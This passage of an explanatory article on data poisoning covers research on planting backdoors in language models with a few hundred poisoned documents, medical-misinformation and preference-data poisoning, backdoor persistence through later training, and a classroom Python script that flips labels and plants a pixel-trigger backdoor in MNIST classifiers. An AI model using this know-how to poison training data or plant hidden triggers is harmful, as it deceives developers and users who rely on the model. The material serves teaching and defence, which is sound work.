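A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20 candidates. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text had visibly broken down.

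The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The table gives the results for 250 documents and the usual amount of clean text. The perplexity figures were read from the curves in Anthropic's account of the study, which the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison's share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
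|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. In the largest run, that is one token in roughly 620,000.

The strongest evidence that the amount of clean data made little difference comes from the models trained on half and double the usual text, because model size stayed the same. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poison documents, whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

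Of the three counts tested, 250 was the lowest that worked, and the true minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250. In the runs with 500 documents, perplexity began to climb after the models had seen only about 100 to 125 of them, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of the number needed. That number was only roughly constant across model sizes. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond after about 110, and the smallest model after about 190.

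### Varying the mixture

Pretraining a large model for every variation would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model family whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from one of these copies and planted a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This behaviour is more specific than gibberish because the model still has to write coherent text.

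Among runs with the same poison count, changing the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% made little difference. The researchers also started runs from three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. (A *batch* is the group of examples that the model processes before each update of its parameters.) With the size of the updates held constant, the model learned the backdoor equally fast from all three. The model almost never switched language without the trigger, and a similar phrase set off the backdoor only occasionally.

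How the poison was spread across batches did matter, because the model needed more poison samples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates, so packing the poison into fewer batches wastes some of it. The effect can be large. In the test with three starting points, every sample in the poisoned batches was poison, and the attack needed about four batches to work well, or about 4,000 samples, since Pythia's batches hold 1,024 each. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered through a huge training set, as in the main experiment, where the poison arrived a document or so at a time.

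Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, and it had not disappeared after at least 1,700 more updates. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though they had too few cases to say why. In another run, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch schedule and then finished the schedule with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further updates, so each equal drop took more updates than the last. The backdoor still worked some of the time when training ended.

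Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For the Llama model, they fitted the attack success rate (ASR) to the number of poison samples $\beta$ and the size of the data set $n$:

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

For the success rate to stay the same as $n$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}\log n$ must stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\log n$ by 5/3, so $\beta$ must rise by $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86)$, or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs three or four extra samples when the data set is 100 times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarizes their experiments and is not a law.

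The number of poison samples needed to plant a backdoor did depend on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update. In a test that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number is therefore not fixed, even for the same model.

### Why a count for backdoors and a rate for quality

A simple calculation shows when the amount of clean data should matter. Consider a single direction in which the model's parameters can move, and call the distance moved $\delta$. Suppose that each of $N$ clean examples adds an average loss of $\frac{h}{2}\delta^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the clean loss curves upward, and that each of $m$ poison samples lowers its own loss by $g\delta$. Training minimises

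$$\frac{N h}{2}\,\delta^2-m g\,\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta=\frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{g}{h}.$$

When poison is rare, $m/N$ is nearly the poison rate $\varepsilon$. The average loss on clean data rises by $\frac{h}{2}\delta^2=\frac{g^2}{2h}\varepsilon^2$. This increase stays the same if both the clean and the poisoned data are doubled, but falls to a quarter if only the clean data is doubled.

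*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models with many parameters. One of its conditions is that the clean loss curves upward in every direction, so $h$ is never zero. A backdoor trigger can violate this condition, as the white square did in the digit classifier, where clean images did not constrain the corner weights. In such an unconstrained direction, $h=0$ and the formula for $\delta$ no longer applies. How far the weights move then depends on the number of poison samples and the size of each update, but not on $N$.

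This would explain why the poison count mattered so much more than the rate in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and why a higher learning rate reduced the count needed. In a language model, $h$ is probably small rather than zero, because the parameters that respond to the trigger also help process ordinary text. A weak pull from clean data would explain why the German backdoor faded slowly. The rate would also start to matter again once the clean data outweighed the poison by a large enough factor. Halder and colleagues measured only the model's quality on clean text, so their work supports the part of this argument about the rate. The part about backdoors is based on the linear example and its fit with Souly and colleagues' results.

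Real training does not follow the square law exactly. Halder and colleagues pretrained language models with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $a$ was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They prove that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum allows only whole-number powers, so some part of real training must break those assumptions.

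Their proposed explanation involves *heavy-tailed* data, in which a few rare examples have very large values and carry much of the useful signal. An owner can limit the influence of poison by capping extreme values, as in the earlier example with class averages, but the cap also discards part of the signal. With the best compromise between these two losses, the damage grows as a fractional power of the poison rate $\varepsilon$. Halder and colleagues derived the exact power for a linear model in which the chance of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$. The damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ if the number of parameters increases in step with the data, and as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ if the data far outnumber the parameters. With $q=4$, the powers are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. In both cases,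 more clean data helps because it lowers $\varepsilon$.

### Poison that clean text contradicts

This distinction matters for campaigns that try to make language models worse in general. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. According to an anonymous source quoted by The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies. At the launch, it was unclear how many websites would take part and how much of the material companies would filter out. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the project's effect on any model.

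The 250-document result is little evidence that a campaign like Poison Fountain would work. Poison Fountain aims for general damage, which depends on the poison rate, whereas the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% requires 10 billion poisoned tokens, or about six million documents of the length used in that study.

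Most of those documents might never be used for training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because AI companies clean and review their data, but it cites no evidence of how well this works. It also warns that poisoning could harm others instead, such as a hospital whose model learns from a narrower data set with fewer checks.

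Poisoning a model with medical misinformation falls somewhere between planting a backdoor and lowering the model's general quality. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) replaced a small share of a language model's pretraining text with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the models produce more harmful medical statements. In one test, inserting 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, about one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The articles cost about five dollars to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

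This attack has no trigger, so a patient could encounter the false claims by asking an ordinary question. The clean training data also include accurate text about vaccines, which contradicts the poison. The poison's share of the text on that subject should matter most, just as the flip rate among zeros mattered more than the rate across all digits. If vaccines accounted for 10 million of the 100 billion tokens, one million false tokens would be about a tenth of the training text about them. Adding text about other subjects would do little to dilute the poison, but adding accurate text about vaccines should help. An effect of 4.8% is also much weaker than that of a successful backdoor, which works nearly every time its trigger appears.

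### Preference data

Preference data can also contain poison that honest data contradict. Two methods for training on them are common. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first trains a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the preferred answers. Both usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

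$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

An annotator who deliberately marks the worse answer is flipping a label. Suppose the better answer's reward is higher by 2, so that honest annotators choose it 88% of the time. If an attacker flips a random 20% of the choices, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of about 1. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but an attacker who concentrates the flips on one subject could reverse the ranking there.

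Researchers have tried several such attacks. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, describe earlier experiments in which attackers changed preference labels, inserted new pairs of answers or planted a backdoor that worked on any prompt. Their own contribution is a theory of how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model follow a chosen *policy*, meaning a complete rule for how it responds. The attacker's problem is

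$$\min_{D}\;|D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\pi^\dagger-\pi^L\rVert_1\le\epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the set of added comparisons, $\pi^\dagger$ the policy the attacker wants and $\pi^L$ the policy the model learns from the honest and added comparisons together. Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted distance between the two policies, not a poison rate.

Nika and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on $|D|$ that depend on the size of the honest data set. This differs from Souly and colleagues' result, but so does the attacker's goal. To replace the whole policy, the attacker must overrule the honest comparisons, while a backdoor adds a rule for inputs that those comparisons never cover. The bounds also suggest that the further the attacker's policy is from the original model, the more closely DPO stays to the original model compared with RLHF. The theory assumes an attacker who knows the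 learning problem completely and can construct a pair of answers that differ in any desired way, so we can infer little from it about what an ordinary annotator could do.

### Does a fixed number of documents poison any model?

Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough to mislead a language model. Souly and colleagues' pretraining result is narrower. A fixed number of poisoned documents, with no filter to remove them, was enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested the main models before any fine-tuning.

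Larger models are plausibly just as vulnerable, but the experiments don't establish it. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant while the number of parameters and the amount of clean data both grew more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues also cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. However, none of the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues used more than 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often train smaller models on far more than that. If clean text does slightly weaken a backdoor, the effect would be most likely to show in those models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

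Harder behaviours may well need more poison. A gibberish backdoor only has to make the model's output incoherent, and according to Anthropic, earlier research had already found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a more complicated behaviour. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples produced a backdoor, whatever their share of the data. This supports the view that the number of poison examples matters more than their share, but it also shows that 250 is not a general threshold.

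Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data, but a real attacker's pages have to survive collection, cleaning and the removal of duplicates. If one page in a hundred gets through, the attacker must publish 25,000 pages to place 250. A filter that discards improbable text would also easily catch long runs of random tokens. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting pages into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer.

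Filters will miss some kinds of poison. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give secret responses to certain prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training data, so a search for the harmful text would find nothing. Some defenders therefore prepare to investigate after a failure. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which can only be used once somebody has noticed that a model generated harmful code. It then searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write that code. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples.

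A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive all later training, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the success rate of the German backdoor fell to almost zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. Zhang and colleagues had found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors for bypassing safety training mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors after pretraining, and these persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

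Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted documents to a finished model that still contains the backdoor. Their clean-up test also favoured the defender, because they knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German and chose examples that trained it to answer in English. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to hope that ordinary safety training removes it.

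## A basic poisoning experiment in Python

A student can try label flipping and a simple backdoor on a laptop, using free software and a public set of handwritten digits. Khan and Abusager ran both attacks on three standard models and offered the results as a baseline for classroom use. The script below follows their setup, so students can compare their results with the published ones. It also measures how models trained without the backdoor respond to the trigger, which Khan and Abusager don't report.

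### The script

The script needs a recent version of scikit-learn, a free Python library for machine learning. You can install or update it with `pip install -U scikit-learn`. Version 1.9.0, released in June 2026, supports Python 3.11 to 3.14 (scikit-learn, 2026). Older versions may be unable to download MNIST because they use an address that no longer works for OpenML, the repository that hosts the data. The fix is listed in scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026).

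```python
import numpy as np
import sklearn
from sklearn.datasets import fetch_openml
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler
from sklearn.svm import LinearSVC

SEED = 42      # fixes the split, the poison and the models
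RATE = 0.20    # poison rate
TARGET = 0     # target class of the backdoor
print("scikit-learn", sklearn.__version__)

# 1. Load MNIST and split it
X, y = fetch_openml("mnist_784", version=1,
                    return_X_y=True, as_frame=False)
y = y.astype(int)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(
    X, y, train_size=8000, test_size=2000,
    stratify=y, random_state=SEED)
X_train, X_test = X_train / 255, X_test / 255

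# 2. The two attacks
def flip_labels(y, rate, rng):
    y = y.copy()
    chosen = rng.choice(len(y), round(rate * len(y)), replace=False)
    y[chosen] = (y[chosen] + rng.integers(1, 10, len(chosen))) % 10
    return y

def stamp(X):
    images = X.copy().reshape(-1, 28, 28)
    images[:, -3:, -3:] = 1.0
    return images.reshape(-1, 784)

def add_backdoor(X, y, rate, rng):
    X, y = X.copy(), y.copy()
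    candidates = np.flatnonzero(y != TARGET)
    chosen = rng.choice(candidates, round(rate * len(y)), replace=False)
    X[chosen] = stamp(X[chosen])
    y[chosen] = TARGET
    return X, y

rng = np.random.default_rng(SEED)
y_flip = flip_labels(y_train, RATE, rng)
X_back, y_back = add_backdoor(X_train, y_train, RATE, rng)
print("labels flipped:   ", np.sum(y_flip != y_train))
print("labels set to 0:  ", np.sum(y_back != y_train))
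print("images stamped:   ", np.sum((X_back != X_train).any(axis=1)))

# 3. Five training sets and three models
training_sets = {
    "clean":       (X_train, y_train),
    "flipped":     (X_train, y_flip),
    "backdoor":    (X_back, y_back),
    "square only": (X_back, y_train),
    "label only":  (X_train, y_back),
}

def models():
    return {
        "logistic": make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(
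            solver="saga", max_iter=300, random_state=SEED)),
        "linear SVM": make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LinearSVC(
            max_iter=5000, random_state=SEED)),
        "forest": RandomForestClassifier(
            n_estimators=100, random_state=SEED),
    }

# 4. Train and measure
others = X_test[y_test != TARGET]
print("data, model, clean accuracy, 0 without square, 0 with square")
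for data, (X_fit, y_fit) in training_sets.items():
    for name, model in models().items():
        model.fit(X_fit, y_fit)
        accuracy = model.score(X_test, y_test)
        without = np.mean(model.predict(others) == TARGET)
        with_sq = np.mean(model.predict(stamp(others)) == TARGET)
        print(f"{data:12} {name:11} {accuracy:.2%} "
              f"{without:.2%} {with_sq:.2%}")
```

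### Step by step

**Loading.** MNIST has 70,000 images, each loaded as a row of 784 brightness values from 0 to 255. OpenML can hold several data sets under one name, so scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.datasets.fetch_openml* recommends setting an exact version, as `version=1` does here. The library saves a copy in a local folder.

The labels load as text, so the script converts them to numbers. Without this step, a student's own code can produce an attack success rate of zero however well the attack worked, because Python treats the text "0" and the number 0 as unequal.

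**Splitting.** The script draws 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images with the same mix of digits as the full set. It scales brightness to between 0 and 1 only after the split, because the scaled full set would take up about 440 megabytes. Khan and Abusager also used the seed 42, but a student's figures probably won't match theirs exactly, because the same seed gives the same images only if the rest of the code and the library version match too.

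`flip_labels` changes the labels of 20% of the training examples. It adds a random whole number from 1 to 9 to each label and keeps the last digit, so adding 5 to a label of 7 gives 2. The new label always differs from the original. The sample code in *Week 4*, Li's lecture on poisoning, instead draws each new label from all ten classes. About one draw in ten returns the original label, so setting the rate to 20% changes only about 18% of the labels.

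`add_backdoor` picks images of digits other than 0, draws a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them 0. Li's backdoor code picks from all classes, so about a tenth of its poison samples already belong to the target class and keep their labels.

Without the `copy()` in `stamp`, the first call on the test images would draw the square on the originals, and every later measurement "without square" would use stamped images.

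**Checking the poison.** The script prints how many labels and images each attack changed. At a rate of 20%, all three counts should be 1,600. A different number means something went wrong before training began.

The loop trains each of the three models from scratch on each of the five training sets. The model settings follow Khan and Abusager, who ran logistic regression for at most 300 iterations. Scikit-learn may warn that the model hasn't converged, but raising the limit would make the results less comparable with theirs. Older tutorials often pass `penalty` or `n_jobs` to logistic regression, but scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025) marks both settings for removal in version 1.10.

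The script prints the version number because a new release can change the results. Version 1.8, for example, corrected how decision trees handle almost constant features, such as the corner pixels of MNIST images.

Each line of output gives the model's clean accuracy, then the share of the 1,803 test images that aren't zeros that it classifies as 0, first without the square and then with it. For the model trained on the `backdoor` set, the last number is the attack success rate.

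A student without an internet connection can use the 1,797 small images of digits that come with scikit-learn, loaded with `load_digits(return_X_y=True)`. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels with brightness from 0 to 16, so 28, 784 and 255 in the script become 8, 64 and 16. The split could be 1,400 training images and 397 test images. A 3-by-3 square would cover 14% of an image and part of some digits, so a single pixel or a 2-by-2 square is a better trigger.

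### The published figures

The table below extends the 5% results on MNIST to higher poison rates and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in the same format. The first four numeric columns show clean accuracy.

| Data set | Model | No poison | 10% flips | 20% flips | 20% backdoor | Attack success rate at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 85.90% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
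| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 80.45% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.40% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 79.75% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.05% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.95% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Label flipping again hurt the two linear models much more than the random forest. Even so, logistic regression on MNIST lost only seven percentage points when a fifth of the labels were wrong, because the correct label is still the most common one after random flips.

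The backdoor's attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100% across both data sets, all three models and all three poison rates. Khan and Abusager conclude that a more accurate model isn't necessarily safer, because the random forest had both the best clean accuracy and the most reliable backdoor. However, the other two models were within a few points of it. Even the lowest poison rate, 5%, was enough for nearly complete success, so we can't tell from these figures which model is easiest to backdoor with little poison.

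### Is a small drop real?

Each accuracy figure comes from a limited number of test images, so part of it is luck. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For $a=0.95$ and $n=2{,}000$, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. With 20% flips on MNIST, the random forest lost 0.75 points, or 15 images. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.73 points, about as large as the drop. Logistic regression lost 7.05 points, more than six times the standard error of that difference.

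The forest's other results also look like noise. Its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose slightly as more labels were flipped, from 83.85% at 5% flips to 83.95% at 10% and 84.35% at 20%. Label flips probably do reduce the forest's accuracy, since all six results are below their clean baselines, but Khan and Abusager used a single seed, and each set of three results shares one baseline. If the clean forest happened to do well on the test images, all three drops would look too large.

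Students can get a more precise answer from the same test set by comparing the two models image by image. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the clean model classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the poisoned model does. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, and if the models are really equally good, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the calculation. Suppose the forest's loss of 15 images came from $b=45$ and $c=30$. The standard error would then be $\sqrt{75}$, or about 8.7 images. The loss would be 1.7 standard errors instead of one, which is more suggestive but still not convincing.

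This calculation accounts only for the random choice of test images. The result also depends on which labels the attack flipped, which images were in the training set and, for the forest, random choices during training. To include this variation, students can put everything after the line that converts the labels inside a loop such as `for SEED in range(10):` and collect the drop from each run. If the drops have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.16 points, which is small enough to confirm or rule out a drop of 0.75 points. The runs are close to independent because each seed draws a new split from the 70,000 images, and two test sets of 2,000 share about 57 images on average.

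An attack success rate of 100% needs the same caution. If the attack succeeded on all 1,803 stamped images, its true failure rate could still be about 0.17%, because an attack with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding on every image in the test.

### How rescaling magnifies the trigger

Both linear models in the script rescale the pixels before training with `StandardScaler`, which subtracts each pixel's average over the training set and divides by its standard deviation. This rescaling makes a rare trigger stronger.

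Suppose a corner pixel is white in a share $p$ of the training images and black in the rest. Its average is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so after rescaling

$$\text{white}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \text{black}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With 5% of the images stamped, rescaling turns white into 4.36 and black into −0.23, a difference of 4.59. If all nine pixels have the same weight for some class, adding the square shifts that class's score by about 41 times the weight, compared with 9 times without rescaling. For a pixel in the middle of the image that is white in half of the pictures, the rescaled difference between black and white is only 2.

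Rescaling magnifies the trigger more when it is rarer. A white pixel's value becomes 2 at a poison rate of 20%, 3 at 10% and about 32 at 0.1%. This partly offsets the disadvantage of having few poison samples. Students can test how much rescaling matters by removing `StandardScaler()` from the two linear models and repeating the experiment at several poison rates.

Rescaling can also affect the clean models. If the nine corner pixels are black in all 8,000 clean training images, the square has no effect on the clean models, and the two shares printed for each of them should match exactly. But if a single digit has a stroke that strays into the corner, `StandardScaler` divides that pixel by a tiny standard deviation. When one image in 8,000 lights a pixel fully, white becomes 89. If that image lights it at only a tenth of full brightness, white becomes almost 900. A tiny weight can then have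 a large effect, and the square may change a clean model's answers although nobody planted a backdoor. This line counts the training images that light each of the nine pixels:

```python
print((X_train.reshape(-1, 28, 28)[:, -3:, -3:] > 0).sum(axis=0))
```

### Controls

The script compares the poisoned model with the clean model to rule out a false success. It also tests the attack's two changes to the training data, adding the square and changing the labels to 0, separately.

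| Training set | Square added | Label changed to 0 | Expected share of stamped images classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clean` | no | no | about the same as without the square |
| `square only` | yes | no | close to zero |
| `label only` | no | yes | about the same as without the square |
| `backdoor` | yes | yes | close to 100% |

In the `square only` set, the square appears only on correctly labelled digits that aren't zeros, so a model can learn from it that an image is *not* a 0. In the `label only` set, about 22% of the non-zero training images have the label 0 when the poison rate is 20%. This may make the model predict 0 a little too often, but the square should make no difference. Only the `backdoor` model is trained on images that pair the square with the label 0. If another model classifies many stamped images as 0, the student should look for a bug or an effect of rescaling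 before claiming that the attack worked.

*Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial notebook for SecML-Torch, covers the same two attacks, and its mistakes show why these controls matter. SecML-Torch is a free library for testing how well neural networks withstand attacks. It reached version 1.4 in 2026 and lists both backdoors and label flipping as built-in features. The notebook trains a small network on 10,000 MNIST images, with a white 4-by-4 square as the trigger and 1 as the target class. As of June 2026, it still contained three mistakes.

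The first is in the poison rate, which is 10% in the explanation and 20% in the code. A student who quoted the explanation would report half the actual rate. Printing the counts, as the script above does, would reveal the mismatch.

The second mistake invalidates the notebook's comparison of a "normal" model with a label-flipped one, because the "normal" model is trained on the backdoored data left over from the first part. The "normal" model reached a clean accuracy of 72.4%, while the model with half of its zeros and ones mislabelled reached 81.6%. A student could conclude that flipping labels improves a model. The fix is to train the "normal" model on the original images, which are still in memory as `training_dataset`.

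The mix-up also shows how much results can vary between runs. The notebook trained the same kind of network twice on the same backdoored data, with the same settings and no fixed seed. One network scored 63.3% on the clean test images and the other 72.4%. This nine-point difference is larger than most of the effects in the table of published figures. Both networks trained on the data for only one pass, and longer training would probably bring their scores closer together.

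The third mistake is that the attack success rate includes test images that already show a 1. The notebook puts the square on images of every digit, and SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* divides the number of images classified as 1 by the total. The result was 43%, or 430 of 1,000. The accuracies for single digits imply that 126 of the test images show a 1. If the network classified all 126 correctly, it misclassified 304 of the other 874 images as 1, an attack success rate of 35%.

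Even the 35% figure may be wrong, because the notebook doesn't set the share of images to stamp when it creates its stamped test set. According to the notebook's explanation, every image gets the square, but SecML-Torch's documentation page, *secmlt.adv.poisoning package*, lists the default share as 10% in one place and as no value in another. Students should count the stamped images before trusting the figure. They should also test the stamped images on a properly trained clean network, since a poorly trained one may classify many images as 1 with or without the square.

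A teacher can hand out the notebook unchanged and ask students to find the mistakes. Students can do the same with Li's lecture. Its clean-label example adds a trigger to pictures of cats and keeps the label "cat". The trigger is then supposed to make the model classify cats as dogs, but training on these pictures would make the model associate the trigger with cats. Measuring the attack success rate would reveal the error.

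### Further experiments

Students can look for the smallest amount of poison that works by testing rates below 0.05 (400 images), where Khan and Abusager started. Rates of 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01 give 8, 16, 40 and 80 poison samples.

A student can also keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the size of the training set. This is a small version of the language-model experiment in which the number of poison documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The random forest suits this test better than the linear models. With a linear model, a larger training set makes the trigger rarer, so rescaling magnifies it more, and a student couldn't separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of training set size.

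A classroom exercise posted on samsclass.info in 2023 trains an SVM with a curved boundary on 2,000 MNIST images, 220 of which show the digit 1. It then relabels some of the 1s as 2s. Before the attack, the SVM wrongly classified 12 of 1,000 test images as 2. It made 11 such errors after 10 labels were flipped, and it made 13 after 30 were flipped.

Thirty flips are about 14% of the ones, far below the 50% needed to make 2 the most common label for a 1. In the next step of the exercise, students flip 100, or 45%. They can also use the script above to plot the share of test ones classified as 2 against the share of training ones relabelled as 2, from 0% to 90%. The curve should rise most steeply around 50%, and will probably start to rise at different points for the forest and the linear models.

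When exactly half of the labels are flipped, chance decides the outcome. The label-flipping part of the SecML-Torch notebook relabels half of the zeros as ones and half of the ones as zeros. Its network then classified 89% of the test zeros as ones but only 8% of the test ones as zeros. Because both labels were equally common for each digit, something as minor as the order of the training images could change the result. Another run might reverse it, so the difference doesn't show that zeros are easier to attack.

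eCampusOntario's *Attack Method and Examples*, a chapter of an open textbook, claims that label-flipped data look clean on inspection. Students can test this by displaying 25 randomly chosen training images with their labels from `y_flip`. At a poison rate of 20%, about five of the labels will be wrong, and most people will spot them. At 0.1%, inspection fails because 25 images are too few and will almost certainly include no flipped labels.

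### Evidence on teaching

There is little research on how to teach poisoning. The most relevant study is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026). They built two capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where a correct solution reveals a hidden code, and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University.

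In the first challenge, students typed sentences into a small text classifier that retrained on each one, until it recognised six products with at least 80% confidence. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one kind of cookie for something else. Students had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve of the 15 students solved the first and none solved the second, though about half thought 15 minutes was enough for the second.

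The researchers had advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and 14 of the 15 students had tried such puzzles before, but only two listed artificial intelligence as a specialty. A class with less experience would probably find the second challenge at least as hard. The sample is also too small to measure the difficulty precisely. Even if one student in six could solve the puzzle, a group of 15 would contain no solver about 6% of the time.

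Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the format effectively engages students' interest, but their results give this little support. Students answered the same opinion questions before and after, and their interest in machine learning did not change. They agreed slightly less than before that such puzzles are a good way to learn about security, but became more positive about using the puzzles to learn machine learning. More of them also saw a connection between machine learning and security. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what the students had learned.

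In a separate survey of 12 professionals, the same researchers found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. This result is doubtful because, in the questionnaire printed with the paper, the item they used to measure concern is about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. None of the 12 mentioned capture-the-flag puzzles as a way to keep up with such attacks.

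Kakkad and colleagues propose that future versions start with the basics of models and confidence scores, then have students implement label flipping and other poisoning attacks, and leave defences for the advanced level. They also want to add hints for newcomers. A working script that students first run and then change fits this order and keeps a whole group from getting stuck. Nobody seems to have tested whether students learn more from a script than from a puzzle.

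### Classroom rules

The experiment is harmless as long as the poisoned data stay where the student made them. Three rules are enough for that.

- **Use toy data only.** MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the small digits in scikit-learn contain nothing private, and no service depends on a student's copy of them.
- **Work on your own machine.** Students attack only models that they trained themselves. They don't send false reports to a real spam filter, mislabel images for a real annotation project or edit public pages to see whether a crawler collects them.
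- **Mark poisoned files and never publish them.** This applies to trained models as well as data. Somebody who finds an unmarked file in a public repository may train on it, and a backdoored model looks normal on ordinary tests.

The script follows the third rule by default, because it keeps the poison in memory and writes nothing to disk. A student who needs the data again, for instance to practise finding the poison, can save them under a name that nobody will mistake:

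```python
np.savez("POISONED_do_not_share.npz", X=X_back, y=y_back,
         y_original=y_train, poisoned=(y_back != y_train))
```

The last entry marks every poison sample, because the attack changed the label of every image it picked. It serves as a warning and as the answer key for testing a detector.

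## Finding poison in the training data

A model's owner can search the training data for poison before using the model. Each search method checks for one kind of difference between poisoned and clean data, and misses poison that differs in another way. Students can count the misses and false alarms exactly because the experiment's script records which examples it poisoned.

### A label check
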